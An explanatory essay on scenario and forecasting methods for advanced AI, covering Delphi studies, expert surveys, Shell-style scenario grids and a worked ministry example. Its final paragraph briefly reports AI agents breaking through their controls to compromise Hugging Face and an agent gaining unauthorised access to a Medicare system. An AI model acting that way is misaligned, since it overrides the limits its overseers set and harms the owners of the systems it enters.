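# How futurists build and judge scenarios about human and machine intelligence

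## What a scenario is and what advanced intelligence covers

A scenario is an internally consistent account of how the future could unfold. Futurists, who study possible futures for governments, companies and research institutes, write scenarios about energy, war and cities. They also write about minds more capable than today's: machines that match or exceed people at intellectual work, and people who raise their own abilities with drugs, genetic changes or devices. American military planners took up the method in the 1950s, and computer scientists adopted it much later. In *Scenarios in Computing Research*, Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2025) found 59 computing papers from the previous decade that used scenarios to explore an emerging technology. About two were published each year up to 2020, compared with 15 in 2024. Just over a third of the 59 dealt mainly with AI.

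### Predictions, forecasts and scenarios

In *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, Gordon and Helmer (1964) distinguished "predicting", which meant naming a single future, from "forecasting", which meant mapping out possible ones. The distinction remains, but the terms have changed. A forecast is now a statement of what will happen, or how probable it is, that is precise enough to check. "AI will do most office work by 2040" is a forecast, and so is "there is a 30% chance that AI will do most office work by 2040". Mapping possible futures is now called scenario work, and a scenario need not include a claim about its likelihood.

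Herman Kahn, the strategist who brought the word "scenario" into planning, described a scenario in *The Use of Scenarios* (1967) as a hypothetical sequence of events that could plausibly lead to some situation. He replied to critics who thought scenarios too far from reality that analysts do not use them to predict. He wanted scenarios to be plausible, but he warned against keeping to the most plausible or probable course, because history often takes turns that observers would have found implausible beforehand.

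Later writers defined the term in so many ways that people in the field often complained about the confusion. Spaniol and Rowland (2018), in *Defining scenario*, collected more than 400 full and partial definitions and found that they largely agree. Under their composite definition, a scenario concerns the future and outside forces, is possible and plausible, takes the form of a story, and belongs to a set of systematically prepared alternatives. A date for human-level AI does not qualify on its own because it has no story. Most science fiction does not qualify either, because it was not prepared as part of such a set. Avin (2024), in *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, adds that novelists and scriptwriters have to entertain, and that few people hold them accountable as guides to the future.

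The requirement that scenarios come in sets is harder to defend. *What 2026 Looks Like* (2021), by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, follows AI along a single detailed timeline. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, still counted it among the scenario projects that informed its own *Advanced AI Possible Futures* (2025). Spaniol and Rowland drew mainly on the literature of intuitive logics, the method associated with the oil company Shell. In that method a team builds a few contrasting stories around key uncertainties, so a definition based on it would naturally include sets. *The current state of scenario development* (Bishop, Hines and Collins, 2007) has a looser wording that suits writing about AI better: a scenario describes a possible future state, tells how such a state might come about, or does both.

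### What is likely, what is possible and what is wanted

*Scenario types and techniques* (Börjeson et al., 2006) sorts scenarios by what the user needs to know. Predictive scenarios answer "what will happen?", exploratory ones "what can happen?", and normative ones "how can a specific target be reached?"

A user who wants to know the likely future of machine intelligence can consult expert surveys and forecasting sites. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reviews both for the research organisation RAND. AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median date of 2047 for when there would be an even chance that machines could outperform people at every task, 13 years earlier than the median in a 2022 survey. On Metaculus, a site that pools its users' forecasts, the median for a less demanding version of human-level AI was about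 2033 in early 2026. Kahn and his co-author Anthony Wiener would have refused to call such estimates scenarios. Börjeson and colleagues acknowledge this but keep predictive scenarios as a category because many practitioners use the word that way.

The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), written for British policymakers, is exploratory. Its five futures run from "Slow Burn", in which progress slows and AI disrupts less than people expected, to "Take-Off", in which AI outperforms experts at almost all cognitive tasks and badly controlled systems pose severe risks. The office does not say how likely each future is, and it leaves out any new action by the UK government so that officials can test their own policies against each one.

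Work on wanted futures starts with a desirable outcome and looks for paths that could lead there, a method futurists call backcasting. Participants at a workshop in Washington in June 2024 did this by imagining themselves in a desirable future with AI (RAND, 2025). The Foresight Institute's "Tool AI" pathway describes one such future, in which people have powerful AI systems and keep control of them. The institute calls the pathway plausible and says it is not prescribing a single preferred outcome, so the pathway falls somewhere between a wanted future and a possible one.

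Shell's *The 2026 Energy Security Scenarios* (2026) includes both exploratory and normative scenarios. For the exploratory scenario "Surge", in which AI transforms the economy, Shell's planners started from plausible assumptions and worked out where they led. For the normative scenario "Horizon", they assumed that society tries to hold global warming to 1.5°C and then worked out how it might do so. Shell concedes that Horizon is based on what is technically possible but "not necessarily plausible". A reader who faults a normative scenario for being unlikely may therefore be judging it by a standard its builders never adopted.

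### The parts of a scenario

Most scenarios have a question, a time horizon and a set of drivers, which are the factors that shape the future being studied. In the British set, the question is how AI might develop and what that would mean for policy, and the time horizon is 2030. The six drivers are the capability of AI, who controls and can access the models, security, adoption, the displacement of labour, and cooperation between countries.

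A trajectory is the course of one driver or technology over time. The British set has three trajectories for AI capability. If progress slows, AI in 2030 outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks; if it continues, AI matches most people at most of them; if it takes off, AI beats experts at nearly all of them. A branching point is where a story can divide, and Kahn tied such points to critical choices. "Slow Burn" and "Open Frontier" share the slow capability trajectory but differ in how widely people adopt AI and how well security measures contain the harm. The end state is the world at the horizon. Bishop and colleagues note that some scenarios describe only the end state, like a day in the life of a future citizen, while others are "future histories" that tell the whole chain of events. Branching points matter far more in a future history because the reader has to see why events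 went one way rather than another.

Choosing drivers takes judgement, and two careful teams have treated job loss differently. The Centre for Future Generations began with 25 candidate drivers and kept nine. It dropped factors that act mainly through other factors, such as a public backlash, and factors that mainly result from others, such as job loss, which depends largely on how autonomous AI systems become. In 2026 the Government Office for Science instead made labour displacement a separate driver, to distinguish how widely people use AI from what that use does to jobs. Two of its scenarios, "Augmented Growth" and "Transformation Economy", have the same capability trajectory, but workers adapt in one and lose their jobs on a large scale in the other. A team that treats job loss as only a consequence of capability will tend to miss that difference, while treating it as fully independent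 risks producing scenarios that could not happen.

Some scenario builders define their drivers more precisely than others. The Centre for Future Generations defined each of its nine drivers as a yes-or-no condition. For example, "Automated AI R&D" is met when AI agents can speed up the entire process of AI research and development at least threefold, whether or not anyone uses them that way.

### Routes to greater intelligence

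Scenarios about advanced intelligence can cover more than computers. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) expected technology to create entities with greater-than-human intelligence, and thought science might do this in several ways. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) lists five routes to superintelligence, which the online *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* summarises. Bostrom uses the term for any intellect much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, so an enhanced person or even an organisation could in principle qualify.

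- Artificial intelligence: people build machines that do intellectual work, whether or not the design resembles a brain.
- Whole brain emulation: researchers scan a brain in fine detail and run a working model of it on a computer.
- Biological cognition: drugs, genetic selection or genetic engineering raise the abilities of living people or of their children.
- Brain-computer interfaces: devices connect a person's brain directly to a computer.
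- Networks and organisations: people and machines work together well enough to solve problems that no member could solve alone.

According to *A Visualization of Nick Bostrom's Superintelligence*, Bostrom thinks brain-computer interfaces are unlikely to produce superintelligence, and he expects biological enhancement alone to produce at most a weak form of it. In *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, published in The Conversation, he judged that emulation would require very sophisticated technology but no deep theoretical breakthrough.

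The routes also affect one another. Smarter scientists could speed up work on AI or emulation, and partly successful attempts at emulation would probably contribute to AI modelled on the brain. These links may matter more to a scenario writer than the ranking, because a route that never reaches superintelligence could still change when another does.

"Human enhancement" is the usual name for the biological and brain-computer routes together, which use drugs, genetics, interfaces or other technology to raise human cognitive ability.

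### AGI and its three separate targets

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no settled definition. Sarma and colleagues use the term mainly for systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level across a wide range of fields. A stricter standard requires AI to match the best human professionals at virtually every cognitive task, including learning new skills. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues instead compared AI with a well-educated adult in ten areas of cognition, and in 2025 scored OpenAI's GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5 at 57%. "Transformative AI" is defined by its effects, and refers to AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution.

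Surveys can use the same term for different standards. In the 2023 survey, "high-level machine intelligence" meant machines that outperform people at every task, but in an earlier survey by Vincent Müller and Bostrom, it meant machines that could carry out most professions at least as well as a typical person.

Forecasters who agree on definitions can still disagree about dates because they have different events in mind. Sarma and colleagues separate three stages. Capability existence comes when a system first has a given ability, probably inside the company that built it. Operational deployment comes when people have worked that ability into widely used products or routines. The onset of societal transformation comes when AI has large, measurable effects on productivity, labour markets, national security or relations between states. Computer scientists usually forecast when a capability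 will exist, while economists usually forecast its economic effects. A researcher who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on labour until 2045 can therefore both be right.

The gaps between stages have sometimes been long. Productivity rose across American manufacturing two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. Software spreads faster, and ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch. Sarma and colleagues add that capable AI might speed up its own deployment. But the delay with electricity came after adoption had begun, so ChatGPT's rapid adoption doesn't show how long the wider effects will take.

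Respondents to the 2023 survey gave a median date of 2047 for high-level machine intelligence and 2116 for the full automation of labour. This 69-year difference cannot be used to estimate the time from capability to use. Sarma and colleagues attribute the later date partly to the need for deployment, but they also cite the difference as an example of how strongly wording affects answers.

Different policies should respond to different stages. A dangerous capability can do harm before most people have access to it, so safety and security measures need to respond to capability. Labour and education policy can respond to economic effects, which leave more time to observe and adjust.

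### Origins and rival views

According to Spaniol and Rowland, Kahn was at RAND studying how a nuclear war might unfold when the humorist Leo Rosten suggested calling his hypothetical narratives "scenarios", a word Hollywood had dropped in favour of "screenplay". Kahn reportedly liked that the word emphasised making a story over forecasting. Helmer and Gordon later developed quantitative techniques, while in France Gaston Berger and Bertrand de Jouvenel founded *la prospective*, a school that centred on preferred futures. At Shell in the 1970s, Pierre Wack created the approach that later became the corporate standard. By 2007 it was so dominant that Bishop and colleagues regretted that most practitioners did not know of the two dozen or so other techniques.

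Futurists still disagree about how to build a scenario. Those who run Delphi studies question experts anonymously in repeated rounds, show them a summary of the group's answers between rounds, and rely on the pooled judgement. Followers of intuitive logics prefer a few contrasting stories with no probabilities attached. Practitioners of morphological analysis list the possible states of each driver, form all the combinations, and remove the inconsistent ones. In cross-impact analysis, experts estimate how one event would change the probability of others. Modellers derive futures from trends and equations, for instance from the growth of computing power. Others follow a single path step by step, in a written narrative or a role-playing exercise, to see what each move leads to.

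Some of the sharpest disagreements arise whichever method futurists use. They differ over whether human enhancement belongs in the same scenario as AI. They also differ over probabilities. The Government Office for Science thinks probabilities cannot resolve deep uncertainty, while forecasters regard them as the only way to find out who was right. Futurists also dispute how well past scenarios did and whether using scenarios improves people's decisions.

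## Pooling expert judgement with Delphi studies and surveys

Gordon and Helmer argued for Delphi studies because governments plan schools, cities and weapons decades ahead, when nobody can know what will be needed. They considered projections of recent trends fairly reliable for five to ten years, but said planners rely increasingly on intuition beyond that. Without a tested theory of long-range change, planners can only choose between casual guesses and guesses collected systematically from people who know the subject. Gordon and Helmer thought even a slight gain in reliability would justify the effort, because so much public policy rests on such guesses.

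A committee is a poor way to collect expert judgements. A persuasive speaker can sway the others, members hesitate to abandon opinions they have stated publicly, and people tend to follow the majority or the most eminent person present. In a Delphi study the experts never meet. They answer questions in rounds, and between rounds an organiser shows them the group's answers and invites them to reconsider. Experts who disagree with the majority give their reasons, which the organiser passes on without names. Gordon and Helmer admitted that some social pressure remains, because each expert sees where the group stands, but they thought it milder than in a meeting. They also hoped that experts who had to explain themselves might begin to supply the theory that forecasting lacked.

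### The 1964 study, round by round

Gordon and Helmer approached about 150 people, and 82 answered at least one questionnaire. Of these, 35 worked at RAND and another seven were RAND consultants, so the sample leaned heavily on one institution. The researchers formed six panels, on scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and future weapons. Each panel received four questionnaires about two months apart and returned an average of 14.5 per round, which makes about 348 in all. The panel on scientific breakthroughs went through these steps:

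1. Panellists listed inventions and discoveries that they considered both urgently needed and feasible within 50 years. The researchers reduced the replies to 49 items.
2. For each item, panellists divided their probability among a series of time periods. The researchers then worked out the year by which each panellist gave the item an even chance.
3. The researchers announced a rough consensus on ten items and invited objections. From the other 39 they chose 17 that seemed worth pursuing, reworded some of them, and asked for new dates, with reasons from anyone who differed from the majority.
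4. Panellists saw the majority view beside the minority's reasons and gave their final dates.

Gordon and Helmer followed two items through the process. In the table, the first figure is the median date, with half the answers on either side, and the range in brackets contains the middle half of the answers.

| Item | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical control over heredity | 1993 (1982–2033) | 2000 (1989–2015) | 2000 (1990–2010) |
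| Personality-control drugs | 2050 (1984–2050) | 2000 (1980–2033) | 1983 (1980–2000) |

The ranges narrowed, as the method's supporters would hope, but the questions had also changed, and some panellists had left while others had joined. For example, "Chemical control over heredity" became the feasibility, "not necessarily acceptance", of correcting some hereditary defects. Gordon and Helmer only conjectured that sharper wording had helped to narrow the ranges, and were even less sure what had moved the medians. The exchange of reasons does not explain the last change in the drugs item. Before round four, panellists read a minority's argument that such drugs would take 50 years or more, because research had barely begun and society would react badly, yet the median date then moved 17 years earlier.

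One question to the automation panel shows how much wording could matter. The researchers first asked when machines would become the most significant intelligence on earth, and some panelists answered "never". The researchers then asked instead about a machine that comprehends standard IQ tests and scores above 150, and the median answer was 1995. After they explained that "comprehends" meant only that the machine could respond to printed questions, the median moved to 1990, with the middle half of answers between 1984 and 2000. Gordon and Helmer presented this as a case of clearer wording producing agreement, but the panel had also ended up dating a much easier achievement than the one it started with.

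Across all the repeated questions, the final range of answers was typically five-eighths as wide as the first. Ranges were also wider for more distant events. If the median date for an event was *x* years ahead, the middle half of the answers ran, on average, from about 2*x*/3 to 5*x*/3 years ahead. For an event expected in 2000, that meant roughly 1988 to 2024. Three of the panels also gave the year by which they were 90% confident an event would happen, which was typically 1.8 times as far away as the year for an even chance. If they gave an event an even chance of happening within 20 years, they would therefore be 90% confident of it within about 36.

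### Why a set of dates is not yet a scenario

Gordon and Helmer then took the most significant developments that the panels expected by a given year and described a world in which all of them had happened. Their world of 1984 had 4.3 billion people, automatic translation, widely accepted personality drugs and a permanent base on the Moon, which nobody has yet built. Their world of 2000 added "sophisticated, high-IQ machines", the correction of hereditary defects, lunar mining and a universal language. They presented their world of 2100, which included control of gravity and a direct link between brain and computer, only as what thoughtful people found conceivable.

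A median date marks an even chance, so a scenario that combines many such developments is much less likely than any one of them. If ten developments each have an even chance by 1984 and do not affect one another, the chance of all ten is one in 1,024. That chance would be higher, perhaps much higher, if some developments made others more likely, but the questionnaires did not cover how one development would change the odds of another. The scenario's contents also depended on the cut-off year. Personality drugs were included in the world of 1984 because their final median was 1983, but their median one round earlier was 2000, which would have excluded them.

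The panels also reasoned separately. The population panel expected growth to level off without famine. The science panel expected commercially efficient synthetic food within 40 years, but the automation panel did not expect an effective worldwide system for distributing goods until well into the twenty-first century. Gordon and Helmer noticed this gap between producing food and getting it to people, and wondered whether the population panel would have remained as optimistic after another round or two.

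Medians can mislead even within one panel. The war panel estimated the chance of a major war within ten years, then estimated it again assuming that governments vigorously pursued the preventive measures each panellist favoured. The panel's median fell by 75%, yet the typical panellist lowered their own estimate by only 25%. Suppose three people put the risk at 8%, 40% and 80%, then lower their estimates to 6%, 10% and 60% respectively. The median falls by 75%, from 40% to 10%, although two of the three lowered their estimates by only 25%. The composite pictures use medians throughout, so they may describe a future that no single panellist expected.

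### Sackman's critique and the replies

Ten years later RAND, which had invented Delphi, published a harsh critique of it. Sackman (1974), in *Delphi Assessment*, examined about 150 Delphi studies and judged the method against professional standards for questionnaires and for experiments with human subjects. He found that organisers chose "experts" in ways nobody could replicate, asked vague questions, and accepted snap judgements on complex issues. In many cases, he wrote, laypeople and experts gave indistinguishable answers. He attributed the convergence between rounds to group suggestion. Above all, he objected that organisers presented raw opinion as systematic prediction without testing it against anything outside the panel. He recommended that governments and companies stop using conventional Delphi until experiments had established its principles.

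Several of these criticisms apply to the 1964 study, and its authors had conceded some of them in advance. They thought perhaps a majority of their questions were ambiguous. They acknowledged that panellists had answered questions outside their expertise, and that they themselves should have pressed harder for the reasons behind minority views. But they argued that the same faults affect every other use of expert judgement, usually more severely. The futurist Joseph Coates replied in 1975 that Sackman had missed the point, because Delphi seeks considered judgement rather than scientific data.

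Coates's defence suits a panel that is weighing policies better than one that is predicting dates, since a date is either right or wrong. Gordon and Helmer's reply is stronger, because planners will consult experts somehow. Sackman's evidence shows that agreement within a panel is a weak sign of accuracy, but not that a committee would have done better. He did not compare Delphi with scenarios, trend projection or other forecasting methods, and he acknowledged that he had suggested, but not proved, that most Delphi results were unreliable. Gordon and Helmer also called it a moot point whether Delphi produced a better consensus than a round-table discussion.

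One of Gordon and Helmer's own panellists raised a different objection, that a forecast can change what it forecasts. An announcement that a country is losing a race may make it try harder and win. Gordon and Helmer answered with some algebra. Let *f*(*x*) be the probability of an event once someone has announced that its probability is *x*. A consistent forecast is a number *x*₀ for which *f*(*x*₀) = *x*₀. If *f* has no jumps and stays between 0 and 1, at least one such number exists. Suppose each announcement partly defeats itself, so that *f*(*x*) = 0.8 − 0.6*x*. Announcing 80% would lower the real chance to 32%, but announcing 50% would leave it at 50%. This removes the logical difficulty, but an organiser would still need to know how people will react, and there may be more than one consistent answer where forecasts fulfil themselves.

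### From Delphi rounds to surveys about AGI

Theodore Gordon later helped to found the Millennium Project, an international network of futurists, and to develop the "real-time Delphi". Participants in this version can return to an online questionnaire whenever they like and see the group's current answers, so they don't have to wait months for the next round. The Millennium Project has questioned experts about the transition from today's AI to AGI, and it used a real-time Delphi in which a larger group assessed possible rules and institutions for governing that transition. Such studies mainly concern what governments should do, and Coates's defence of the method is most persuasive for questions of that kind.

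Most surveys about when advanced AI will arrive don't use Delphi's repeated rounds. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports a 2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Each researcher answered once and alone. The sample is far larger than any 1964 panel, and answering alone removes the pressure to conform, but respondents don't have to consider colleagues' counter-arguments.

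This survey's forecast for machines outperforming people at every task was 2047, but its forecast for the full automation of labour was 2116. The 69-year gap is one of the clearest known cases of a framing effect, in which the form of a question changes the answer. Jobs consist of tasks, so machines that were better at every task should be able to do every job. Grace and her colleagues told respondents to both questions to consider feasibility and ignore adoption, so the deployment time that Sarma and colleagues cite should explain little of the gap. More probably, people asked about whole occupations think of obstacles that don't occur to them when they are asked about tasks.

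Sarma and colleagues note that even different framings of a single definition can move the estimate by 10 to 15 years. The answer to the task question shifted by about as much, 13 years, between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, while the date for full automation came forward by 48 years, from 2164. Because Grace and her colleagues kept their wording the same, the direction of change is more trustworthy than either date. The 2023 answers are now three years old and are best read as a record of what researchers thought soon after ChatGPT appeared.

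### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and judge forecasts, set up a panel in 2025 to question the same people every month. It wants to find out what computer scientists, economists, technologists and the public expect of AI, and why (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). The panel also includes about 60 "superforecasters", people with unusually accurate records in earlier forecasting tournaments. Members give probabilities and written reasons on subjects ranging from robotics to the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. The institute plans to continue the panel for three years.

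This design addresses two of the older complaints. Some questions concern the near future, so events can test the answers, as Sackman demanded. Panel members also stay on between surveys, so researchers can distinguish changes in opinion from changes in who answered. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), 264 experts and superforecasters rated AI's likely importance by 2040 again after nine months, on a ten-point scale where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three-quarters of participants changed their rating by no more than one point.

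Wording still causes trouble. In an early survey wave, the Forecasting Research Institute described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030, and asked experts what share of the panel would eventually choose each as the closest match to reality. For rapid progress, their average answer was 23%. The institute first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, but an expert could be certain that rapid progress will not happen and still expect 23% of colleagues to say that it has. Readers objected, and the institute corrected both the report and its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*.

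The panel's date for AGI should be read with similar care. In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that costs no more than five times as much as human labour and outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree, before 2100, that such a system existed. Assuming they would agree, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065.

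Experts see an even chance of AGI by 2050 only if the panel does reach agreement. With an 80% chance of agreement, the overall chance by 2050 is about 40%. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional forecast reaches 62.5%, somewhere in the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because they combine the medians of two separate answers.

The same wave gave an early sign that the panel was underestimating progress. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures them by the length of the software tasks they can complete, counted in the hours a human expert would need. When the survey opened on 20 April, the best system could handle tasks of about 1.5 hours with 80% success. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of three hours and six minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.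 Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that AI experts generally underestimated it, though by less than superforecasters and the public did. This evidence suggests that expertise improves forecasts, contrary to Sackman's suspicion, but that a panel of experts can share the same bias.

### Asking what follows from faster progress

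More recent waves bring pooled judgement closer to scenario work by asking panellists to forecast what would follow in different scenarios. The Forecasting Research Institute describes a world of slow progress by 2030, in which AI is a capable assistant, and one of rapid progress, in which it matches or surpasses the best people at cognitive and physical work. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), panellists estimated the chance that, by 2100, AI would cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert put it at 2% after slow progress and 10% after rapid progress. The institute also calculated AI's share of all catastrophic risk for each respondent before taking the median, which avoids the problem with the 1964 war figures. The median share was about two-thirds in the rapid world and 30% in the slow one.

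The tenth wave, in June and July 2026, covered benefits. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* contains these medians from the experts, among others:

| Forecast | Recent level | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria, 2050 | 2.5 million | 1.65 million | 0.5 million |
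| US life expectancy, 2100 | 79 years | 85 years | 95 years |

The experts also expected that, after rapid progress, advanced economies would grow by 5% a year in 2050, more than double their recent rate, while growth in developing economies would stay close to 6%. They expected life satisfaction to change very little.

These figures describe a future better than Gordon and Helmer's composites do, because everyone started from the same description of AI in 2030, but they still do not form one coherent story. Some panellists thought AI would relieve poverty and so reduce deaths from disease in the poorest regions. Others thought manufacturing would return to advanced economies, closing off the route by which poor countries have grown rich. The medians reflect both arguments, so a reader who combines the medians could end up with a world that has the first group's health gains and the second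 group's economic setbacks.

Organisers may soon need human panels less for ordinary questions. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on traditional forecasting questions, while a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. He lists conditional questions, about how one event would change the chances of another, among the remaining challenges. The panel's questions about slow and rapid progress are conditional, and they are harder to check because only one of the two scenarios will happen.

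## Writing several contrasting stories without odds

Futurists who use intuitive logics write a separate story for each of several contradictory arguments, which a panel's medians would blend together. They leave out odds partly because managers who see one story marked as most likely may plan only for that one. They want to change how decision-makers see their situation, and they think a few plausible, very different stories do this better than a forecast.

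### Wack's case against forecasts

Pierre Wack ran planning at Shell's French company before he joined the group's central planners. Forecasts are often reasonably accurate, and Wack argued in *Scenarios* (1985) that this makes them dangerous. Forecasters assume that tomorrow will resemble today, so their forecasts work until conditions change sharply, which is when a company most needs them. In the summer of 1981, the median of five prominent forecasts was for the US economy to grow by 2.1% in 1982, but it shrank by 1.8%. Wack did not think hiring better forecasters would solve the problem.

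His own first attempt at scenarios didn't solve it either. In France he built four scenarios from two uncertainties, whether natural gas would be plentiful and whether the government would loosen the rules that favoured national oil companies. They led only to obvious strategies that conflicted with one another. In 1971 Shell's central planners wrote four scenarios for the whole group. These were consistent and covered a wide range, but top managers could not see what to do with them because they only listed things the managers did not know. The same managers routinely decided whether to risk $5 million or $50 million on exploration, but they had geology to guide those decisions.

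Wack's remedy was to look for what was already settled. If heavy monsoon rain falls on the upper Ganges, anyone who knows the river can predict that the flood will reach Rishikesh within two days and Benares about a week after the rain. He called such consequences "predetermined". His team then studied what each oil producer stood to gain. Saudi Arabia could not usefully spend all the income from the oil that companies wanted it to pump, so it would do better to leave some of the oil in the ground. Iran's reserves would soon begin to shrink, which gave it a reason to raise prices. Meanwhile, the United States, Europe and Japan were importing more oil every year. By 1973 the planners were certain that the oil price would rise steeply, and were unsure only when it would rise, by how much and how people would react.

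Shell's planners used contrasting stories to get managers to question their expectations. Many at Shell expected the industry to keep expanding, so in 1972 the planners wrote a scenario in which it did. They called it "three miracles" after the three things it required. First, every oil province had to yield the reserves needed, and Shell's exploration staff gave each a 30% chance. Even with only three provinces, the chance of all succeeding would be below 3% if the finds were independent. Second, the producing countries had to run down their oil to suit their customers. Third, no war or accident could interrupt supply, because there would be no spare capacity.

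No more than a third of Shell's main decision centres acted on the 1972 scenarios. Wack concluded that he should have tried to change the picture of the world on which managers act, instead of trying to produce a good document. *A perceptive and persistent pioneer* summarises his view that the stories had to describe different worlds rather than different outcomes in the same world. According to Schoemaker and Phadnis (2026), in *How to Make Scenario Planning Stick*, Shell's later scenarios, even if less farsighted, had far more effect because senior leaders were more involved in them.

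Wack also thought that a set should include one story close to what managers already believe, because they may reject a set that seems completely unfamiliar. *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) summarises a similar reaction by leaders at NASA's Johnson Space Center in 2006. A team from outside the leadership had written three futures that took commercial spaceflight seriously. Many leaders thought this unrealistic and wrote their own, yet the centre later adopted the team's idea of linking NASA with companies and foreign partners. The account comes from a long-serving insider, and the growth of commercial spaceflight might have changed the leaders' minds anyway.

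### The steps, with a worked example

Peter Schwartz learned the method at the research institute SRI International and at Shell's London offices. In 1988 he and his associates founded the consultancy Global Business Network. In *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios?*, Millett (2014) calls Schwartz's book *The Art of the Long View* the bible of most practitioners. The grid of two crossed uncertainties, which had disappointed Wack in France, became the method's standard form.

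Suppose an education ministry is deciding in 2026 how many university places in law, medicine and engineering to plan for in 2036. Its team would go through these steps:

1. **Set the focal question.** The team ties the scenarios to a decision: which professional courses should the country pay for, when AI may do much of the graduates' work? FoAM's *The Schwartz/Global Business Network Approach*, a guide from an arts and research network, recommends the method for groups with one complex and urgent question.
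2. **Scan for drivers.** The team lists forces close to the ministry, such as examination rules and teachers' pay, and wider ones, such as birth rates, AI progress and the ownership of AI systems.
3. **Rank them by impact and uncertainty.** The number of 18-year-olds matters a great deal but is fairly certain, since everyone who will turn 18 in 2036 has already been born. It therefore goes into every story with much the same value. Drivers that are both important and uncertain are candidates for the axes.
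4. **Choose the axes.** FoAM allows one to three, but teams usually take two. The ministry chooses the speed of AI progress, from slow to fast, and control of the most capable systems, from concentrated to dispersed.
5. **Write the stories.** Each quadrant needs a name, a sequence of events and an end state. Schwartz and Ogilvy (1998), in *Plotting Your Scenarios*, want absorbing, convincing narratives, but Bishop and colleagues found that most accounts of scenario methods give little guidance on writing them.
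6. **Test decisions and choose early signs.** The Asian Productivity Organization's *Strategic Foresight Scenario Planning* (2019), a training manual, puts implications, options and indicators after the storytelling, and ends with how to communicate the results.

The ministry's four stories might look like this:

| | Concentrated control | Dispersed control |
|---|---|---|
| **Slow progress** | *Subscription*: a few companies sell good assistants, and wealthy schools buy more of them. | *Toolbox*: cheap AI tools are everywhere, teachers adapt them, and the professions keep their shape. |
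| **Fast progress** | *Two Suppliers*: two companies own systems that do most professional work. | *Expert in Every Pocket*: anyone can run such a system, and a professional licence loses much of its value. |

*Two Suppliers* needs a chain of events to become a story. In 2029 two foreign companies release systems that can do most of a junior lawyer's or engineer's work, and nobody else can afford to train a rival. Employers stop hiring graduates for routine tasks, and applications to law schools halve within three years. By then the ministry is renting its AI tutors and examiners from the same two companies. When one changes its terms in 2033, a third of the country's courses have to change.

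The team now tries its options in all four worlds. Long courses with fixed numbers of places suit *Toolbox* but leave many graduates without work in the two fast stories. Letting universities move places between subjects each year costs more, but the ministry could accept this in all four. O'Reilly's *Scenario Planning for AI and the Jobless Future* recommends looking for a strategy like this, which improves the chances of success across all the futures.

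For early signs, the ministry could record each year the longest professional task that AI completes unaided, which bears on speed, and how many months pass before people can freely download a system as good as the best commercial one, which bears on control. O'Reilly's *What If AI in 2026 and Beyond* calls such evidence "news from the future". It contrasts AI as an economic singularity with AI as a normal technology. If AI is a normal technology, it expects companies to write off much of their current investment, as they did with surplus fibre-optic cable after 1999. Large write-offs would point towards the slow half of the ministry's grid, although companies can also overspend on a technology that later proves transformative.

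### What the two axes hide

The speed axis combines AI capability and deployment, which Sarma and colleagues treat separately. Suppose courts insisted on human lawyers for fifteen years after AI outperformed them. The ministry would have to call that world either fast or slow, but the delay would matter more to its law schools than the date AI overtook lawyers.

Concentrated control is just as broad a category. A single company, a single government or an international agency could hold the most capable systems, and the ministry would deal with each very differently. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* maps five scenarios onto nearly the same axes, with progress either fast or gradual and development either centralised or decentralised. In *Advanced AI*, the paper behind it, Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that they have not defined the axes precisely and that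 the placement is approximate. This is less of a problem for them because they built their scenarios from more factors and used the map mainly to display them. A team that derives its stories from the axes needs more precise definitions.

The two axes may also depend on each other. If rapid progress requires computers that only a few companies can afford, *Expert in Every Pocket* is much less likely than *Two Suppliers*, but the grid gives them equal space. Wack's study of the oil producers suggests also asking what each player stands to gain. A company with the best model has a reason to keep it private, while a company that has fallen behind may give its model away to undercut the leader's prices. A single story could then move the country from one quadrant to another, with control concentrated in 2029 and dispersed by 2032.

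At both ends of the control axis, somebody is in control. Snyder (2026), a senior fellow at the Wharton School, sets out four trajectories for business leaders in *Four Scenarios for AI in 2030*, published in November. Snyder begins with recent events that point towards very different futures. In one event, AI agents broke through their controls and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In another, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian Medicare system. The ministry's team could not place either event on its axis, which shows which people control the systems but not whether the systems stay within their limits. The team planned to look for signs only after writing its stories. Snyder's opening suggests doing some of that work first, and checking which recent events each proposed pair of axes would leave out.

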